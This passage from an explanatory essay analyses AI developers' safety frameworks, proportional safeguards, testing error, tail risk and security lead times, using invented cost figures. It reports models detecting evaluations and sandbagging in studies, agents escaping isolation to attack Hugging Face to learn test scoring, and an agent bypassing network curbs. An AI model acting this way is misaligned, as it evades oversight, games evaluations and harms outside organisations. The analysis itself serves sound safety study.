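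OpenAI's framework of April 2025 still allows the company to lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) criticises the companies for setting their own thresholds, judging their own compliance and revising the rules at will.

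OpenAI's last condition stops it from lowering its safeguards to the level of its weakest competitor's, but that competitor still determines how far OpenAI may lower them. If a competitor offers an equivalent of model C with no safeguards, standard safeguards are enough to be more protective.

Both companies' clauses require them to judge their competitors' safeguards from outside, which is hard because companies use thresholds differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some treat a threshold as a reason to stop development or release, while others treat it as a signal to apply the next set of safeguards. Anthropic qualifies its promise to match its competitors with the words "as far as we can tell".

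### When every developer cites the others

Suppose five developers each sell a model like C without safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of the five models. The harm is $1,000 million a year, but each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, because the harm would stay the same if it withdrew its model. A developer that adopts strict safeguards alone spends $150 million and averts no harm, but if all five adopt them, they spend $750 million and avert $980 million of harm.

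If the developers care about everyone's losses, each has good reason to protect its model once the other four have done so, since it would then prevent $980 million in losses at a cost of $150 million. Commitments that depend on what competitors do are designed for this case. But if every developer adopts Anthropic's wording and promises to match the others once they all have strong safeguards, none of them has promised to go first.

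The commitments help even less if developers count only their own losses. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would have to spend $150 million to avoid $98 million of its own losses, even if the other four had already acted, so a regulator would have to make it comply.

Total risk can also grow through a series of small increases. Suppose five developers take turns releasing a model that adds $30 million a year to the harm that existing models make possible. Standard safeguards on the newest model would cost $30 million a year and prevent $24 million of harm, so each developer decides against them. After 20 releases, the harm is $600 million a year. If each developer had instead kept standard safeguards on its current model, they would together spend $150 million a year, and $120 million of annual harm would remain.

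Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If an open-weight equivalent of model C is already widely available, a developer that keeps its strict safeguards mainly inconveniences its own users. But using marginal risk to judge whether the total risk is acceptable is a mistake, because no developer is responsible for the total. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than individual companies.

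A developer can also base its safeguards on those of its strongest competitor instead of its weakest. In July, FAR.AI published a minimum standard based on attacks that are public and that other frontier developers already resist. Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards at similar cost works the same way. If one company has made a safeguard work at a reasonable price, the others will find it harder to claim that the safeguard is impractical.

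### Assessments of Anthropic's change

Williams and Freund, who were giving their own views and not GovAI's, at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. Their main worry was that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the public, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would have the same effect.

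They were less worried than some others because they had never thought a pause likely. In their view, if Anthropic had retained the promise and its exception for competitors, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

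The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company's announcement in November that it had met the automated-research threshold fits this explanation. But it made the announcement to investors, and may have had other reasons to tell them.

Honesty also has drawbacks. Many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund report that some of them have lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments. They also worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs, without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

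Critics argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, had said that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Anthropic has since partly addressed this criticism through Amodei's call for a law based on thresholds.

Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither step would be much of a burden, and a competitor that ignored them would gain almost no advantage.

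## Whether proportional rules underprotect the most capable models

A company that is far ahead of its competitors cannot use them to excuse weak safeguards, because their models can't do what its model can. Proportional rules are strictest for such a company, but critics think they are still too weak. The company's tests miss some of what the model can do, and the largest disasters are hard to include in a risk estimate. Defences take longer to build than the next model does, and the company itself decides when stricter ones are due. Three philosophers also object that safeguards that work for a while may lead to a worse failure later.

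### Tests that understate capability

Most errors in testing make a model look safer than it is, since a model may fail a test only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will almost certainly see it fail, but an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the models' capabilities was low. In the same update, it allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, to avoid rushed work. That should make each round better, but models may also improve more between rounds.

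People also find better ways to use a model after testing ends. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most of them raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Anthropic's original safety buffer was a factor of six in effective compute, so one technique that testers missed could use up most of it.

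A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and both did so while scoring normally on other subjects. This is evidence that models can hide an ability when told to, but not that they want to.

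These errors can change which safeguards are the better choice. Suppose a developer's best estimate of a model's H is $500 million a year. With the invented costs used throughout, the total is $130 million for standard safeguards and $160 million for strict ones, so standard safeguards are better. But suppose the tests leave H equally likely to be $100 million, $500 million or $3,000 million. The average is then $1,200 million, and the expected total is $270 million for standard safeguards and $174 million for strict ones. Strict safeguards are now better, although the middle estimate is still $500 million.

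Uncertainty changes the answer only when the errors are lopsided. If the three possibilities were $100 million, $500 million and $900 million, the average would still be $500 million and standard safeguards would still be the better choice. Errors about harm are usually lopsided, because the true figure cannot be below zero but can be many times the estimate.

A safety buffer is a rough way to allow for this. In the example, the average is 2.4 times the best estimate, so a developer that keeps using best estimates should bring in strict safeguards at about $278 million instead of $667 million. Better tests would also be worth paying for. If they revealed the true figure before the developer chose, its average total would be $130 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $44 million a year for them.

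Nobody knows how wide the buffer should be, which is why Anthropic dropped its factor of six in 2024. By February 2026 it was having similar difficulty with the thresholds. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic responded by writing a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a kind of buffer, but it only requires a report and doesn't trigger any added protection.

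A buffer does not help much against a model that hides its ability on purpose, since its score could understate that ability by any amount. Training the model further is a better way to reveal what it can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the skills back without the password. It is less certain that this would work on a model that had learned to hide a skill by itself.

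### Rare disasters and Weitzman's theorem

The three-way example depended almost entirely on its worst case, and estimates of real catastrophes can depend even more on theirs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprotected model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs at least $1 billion, and that disasters become five times rarer with every tenfold increase in size. Disasters of $1 billion to $10 billion then add about $23 million a year to H, and each further tenfold band adds twice as much as the last. If the developer counts only disasters up to $1 trillion, H is about $163 million and standard safeguards are enough. If it counts up to $100 trillion, H is about $720 million and strict safeguards are the better choice. More than half of that $720 million comes from disasters of $10 trillion to $100 trillion, which have a yearly probability of about 1 in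 78,000.

If disasters became twenty times rarer with each step instead of five, each band would be half the size of the one before, and H could never exceed about $43 million. Developers have no record of past AI disasters from which to judge which assumption is closer to the truth.

The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result he called the dismal theorem. People have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, so the spread itself is uncertain. Weitzman showed that accounting for this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes much more likely than a bell curve implies. Their probability still falls as they get worse, but slowly, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. He also assumed that each further loss does more harm as society gets poorer, and that this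 harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the total harm, weighted by probability, has no upper limit. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for a little guaranteed consumption in the future.

Weitzman pointed out that a cap on what society would pay to avoid extinction makes the amount worth spending finite again, and he did not recommend spending everything. That amount depends heavily on the cap, which is the number people know least about. He concluded that ordinary cost-benefit figures for climate policy deserve less confidence than economists give them.

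William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tails are fat enough and the aversion to catastrophe is strong enough. He objected in particular to an assumption that implies society would pay an unlimited amount to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if losses are limited, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as strict a policy as a fat-tailed one. Both accept that the worst cases matter but deny that they make every calculation pointless.

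The two readings of Weitzman have different implications for AI safeguards. If H is infinite, proportionality fails because the remaining harm is infinite under both standard and strict safeguards, so the formula cannot rank them. This holds for any model with any chance of contributing to a catastrophe, even a weak one, so weak and strong models would need the same protection.

If H is finite but comes mostly from rare disasters, proportionality still holds, and the gap between strong and weak models probably widens, because a model that only helps with small crimes adds nothing to the largest bands. A developer should therefore state the size of the disasters its estimate includes. For example, the biosecurity forecast of up to 1,500 expected deaths a year counted every epidemic as killing exactly 100,000 people.

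### Security that arrives late

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its systems were responsible.

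OpenAI then tightened its isolation and monitoring and held back some training. A similar but smaller incident followed on 20 September. An agent in a training run got through a fault in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused most work in which its most capable models use tools until it had added more safeguards.

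KTVU lists similar intrusions by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during security tests. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an outside testing firm. Google disclosed its three cases, which dated from May, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. In one of them, the model got in by guessing passwords. These are ordinary mistakes, and nobody would have noticed them with a weaker model. The models became able to exploit such mistakes before the companies became good at avoiding them.

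All of these models were being tested, which is a problem for any rule that sets safeguards only after test results are in. The developer needs strong containment to find out safely whether a model needs it. It can avoid this circularity only by choosing the containment for each test based on the most dangerous result it considers plausible.

Slow construction causes the same problem on a longer timescale. If a defence takes T months to build and a model's H doubles every D months, the developer has to start building when H reaches

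threshold × 2^(−T/D)

Suppose strict security takes 18 months to build and H doubles every six months. The developer must then start three doublings before H reaches $667 million, when H is one eighth of that, or about $83 million. In the invented series, it must already be building strict security while it sells model B. If progress speeds up and H doubles every three months, it must start six doublings ahead, when H is about $10 million, the harm from model A.

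A speed-up of that size is no longer far-fetched. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate concerns tasks that are easy to measure, so dangerous capabilities may be rising faster or slower. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration feeds on itself, leads to superintelligence within a year. She does not present this as a forecast everyone should adopt, but if anything close to it happened, security that takes years to build would come too late.

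A developer may also be slow to notice an acceleration. Zinner traces one paragraph of Anthropic's stock market prospectus through its revisions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred.

Some safeguards do keep up with capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. AI can speed up this kind of work as much as it speeds up capabilities research, but it helps less with vetting staff or rebuilding a data centre. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release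 of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights, and that it has paused the general release of new advanced models while safeguards catch up. The company also delayed training its next model by six weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last longer if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

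Waiting is the only safeguard a developer can always have ready in time, so a proportional rule needs a credible commitment to stop as well as a list of stricter measures. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to stopping only in particular circumstances.

### Developers as judges of their own models

When estimates are uncertain, a developer can also choose the convenient one. In the earlier example, a developer that used its $500 million estimate instead of the $1,200 million average would adopt standard safeguards and save $120 million a year. Society's expected loss would rise by $96 million a year, and the developer could defend its estimate in good faith.

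The best-known dispute of this kind is over what strict protection has to include. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", as well as insiders whom a state had compromised, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. Previously, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

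Anthropic called the revision minor. Greenblatt, the researcher behind the password experiments, disagreed in a post on LessWrong that month. Anthropic classed any insider with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated, and he thought this might cover a large share of its technical staff. Outside criminals often work by taking over an employee's account, so he also doubted that a company could stop those criminals if it couldn't stop the employee. He welcomed the new protections but objected to Anthropic quietly weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it.

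In Greenblatt's summary, the company reasoned that theft of the weights played little part in the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. It thought an amateur who wants help with a weapon will ask the chatbot rather than steal the model, and a model that can do a junior researcher's work is dangerous mainly inside the company. Greenblatt replied that somebody might steal the model for other reasons, and it could then spread to people who would misuse it.

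The company's argument is proportional because it matches the defence to the threat, and it might be right about that model. The timing is harder to defend, since an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it had reconsidered the threat or because it could not meet the old wording by the release date. The change could also have a large effect. Suppose insiders would account for an extra 5% of invented model C's harm, so that strict safeguards let through 7% instead of 2%. The total for strict safeguards would rise from $170 million to $220 million, close to the $230 million for standard safeguards.

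Developers have also acted cautiously when the evidence was uncertain. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, saying only that it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. In February 2026, it gave the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating for cyberattacks.

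These decisions cost the companies money and are evidence that they do not always take the lowest estimate. But precaution was also convenient for Anthropic. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it could release a model that had crossed the threshold once it had the ASL-3 safeguards in place and had confirmed that the model needed nothing stricter. By applying those safeguards early, it could release Opus 4 on time without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold, which it could not do. Developers seem willing to be cautious when they can meet the stricter level. A proportional rule is tested when they cannot, and at that point Anthropic changed the rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, calls the new version a plan of action that depends on trust.

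In November 2026, Anthropic activated part of its policy, very probably the threshold for automated research, since that is the only threshold it is known to have declared met that month. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at that time, so investors learned of the activation from a legal filing, in which the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

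The logging and AI analysis planned for this threshold are meant to catch suspicious behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves, which partly closes the gap that the 2025 footnote opened. Another planned measure, internal testing that does better than the bug bounty, matches the goal the company had completed in October, at least for chemical and biological weapons. Zinner points out that readers cannot check the determination because it rests on forecasts that the company has not published.

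METR's researchers saw much of the private evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is more than an ordinary consultant could do.

The stock market debut sharpened the criticism. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accused its leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while, by his account, telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. Investors do not always reward haste. WPXI reports that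 Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the training delay, though a single day's price can have many causes.

### Safeguards that postpone the failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, offer an argument against safeguards that starts from the assumption that AI is extremely dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. Giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The argument about AI has the same four premises:

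1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle. They expect most readers to want to reject the conclusion, and they ask which premise those readers should give up. They do not apply the argument to precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

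To test the premises, suppose a developer builds three models in turn, and a failure would cost $1 billion for the first, $10 billion for the second and $100 billion for the third. Each model has a 50% chance of failing without safeguards, 10% with standard safeguards and 2% with strict ones. Three policies each apply one of these levels to every model, and a fourth uses no safeguards on the first model, standard ones on the second and strict ones on the third. The table gives the expected harm under each policy, excluding the cost of the safeguards.

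| Invented figures, $ billion | The third model is certain to fail; development ends at the first failure | The third model can succeed; development ends at the first failure | The third model can succeed; development continues after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 28.0 | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| Standard on all three | 82.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Strict on all three | 96.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Rising with capability | 46.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

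The first column reproduces the climber's case, in which better safeguards lead to greater harm. In the other columns, where the last failure is not certain, any safeguards are better than none. The argument therefore depends on assuming that the last failure is certain.

Its defenders have a serious case for that premise. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, so its reliability has a limit. If no developer can get the chance of failure below 2% per model, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 35 models and keeps rising. If the damage also grows tenfold with each model, strict safeguards would leave $2 billion of expected harm from the third model and $20 billion from the fourth. Cappelen and colleagues add that near-perfect safety requires fine control, while causing damage does not. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally, chance fluctuations would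 sooner or later make danger exceed safety.

But failure becomes certain only if people go on building more powerful models forever. People might decide to stop at a safe level, which the climber in the story cannot do. The argument supports a limit on capability better than it supports removing safeguards, and the paper mentions bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

The argument also assumes that the first failure is the one that counts. Some opponents of the three philosophers reply that people learn from failures, and the philosophers answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. That answer works only if each climb ends with its first fall. In 2026 several developers' models broke into other organisations, nobody died, and the companies changed their practices and carried on. These events were far below the 10,000 deaths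 in the definition, but they suggest that existing safeguards do not suppress every small warning and that a failure does not end development, which is the situation in the last column.

A more convincing part of the argument is that measures that make AI seem safe may attract money, which brings more powerful systems sooner. Anthropic, whose reputation rests partly on safety, raised more than $81 billion from its share sale, though there is no way to tell how much of that its safeguards attracted. Critics of Anthropic make much the same complaint without the philosophical argument. The objection applies to safety measures that let a developer go faster, but not to a decision to wait.

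Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures reduce the damage from a failure as well as its chance. They compare these measures to handles fixed to a rock face, which help a climber up but also let her catch herself. A developer can limit damage in this way if it can withdraw a model or cut off a user. It loses that ability once somebody steals the weights, because the theft can't be undone.

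### Which objections reach proportionality itself

A developer could average over all its estimates, build defences for the models it expects to have, and let an independent body decide when a threshold is crossed. Most testing errors would then no longer mislead it, because its average would include the possibility that the tests were wrong. The risk of rare disasters would lower its thresholds without removing them, unless it accepted Weitzman's infinite case. The objections about testing errors and rare disasters therefore apply to relying on a single best estimate, which is common but which the proportionality principle doesn't require. A model that hides its abilities well would still defeat this approach, as it would any rule that depends on measuring capability.

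The argument about the doomed climber is an objection to safeguards in general. In the table, safeguards that rise with capability do slightly better than safeguards that are strict throughout if development ends at the first failure and the last model can succeed. This is because a minor early failure sometimes prevents a severe late one.

When developers misjudge their own models, the fault lies with the people applying the rule, but proportional rules are more exposed to this problem because they require more decisions that developers could get wrong. Requiring strict safeguards on all four invented models would leave a developer nothing to decide, but would cost $308 million a year more than the best choice for each model. If the developer would otherwise leave model C with no safeguards, society would lose $830 million a year, so the uniform rule is cheaper if the chance of that mistake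 is above about 37%. If the developer's likely mistake is choosing only standard safeguards for model C, society would lose $60 million a year, and the uniform rule would cost more than the mistake even if the mistake were certain.

The strongest objection to proportionality itself is that security takes time to build. When progress is slow, a developer can start early and still give its models different levels of security. But if H doubles every three months and the defence takes 18 months to build, the developer has to start when its models are at the level of model A, and it may as well secure everything it builds to the standard that its next few models will need. This is less of a problem for deployment safeguards, so a developer can still choose them model by model.
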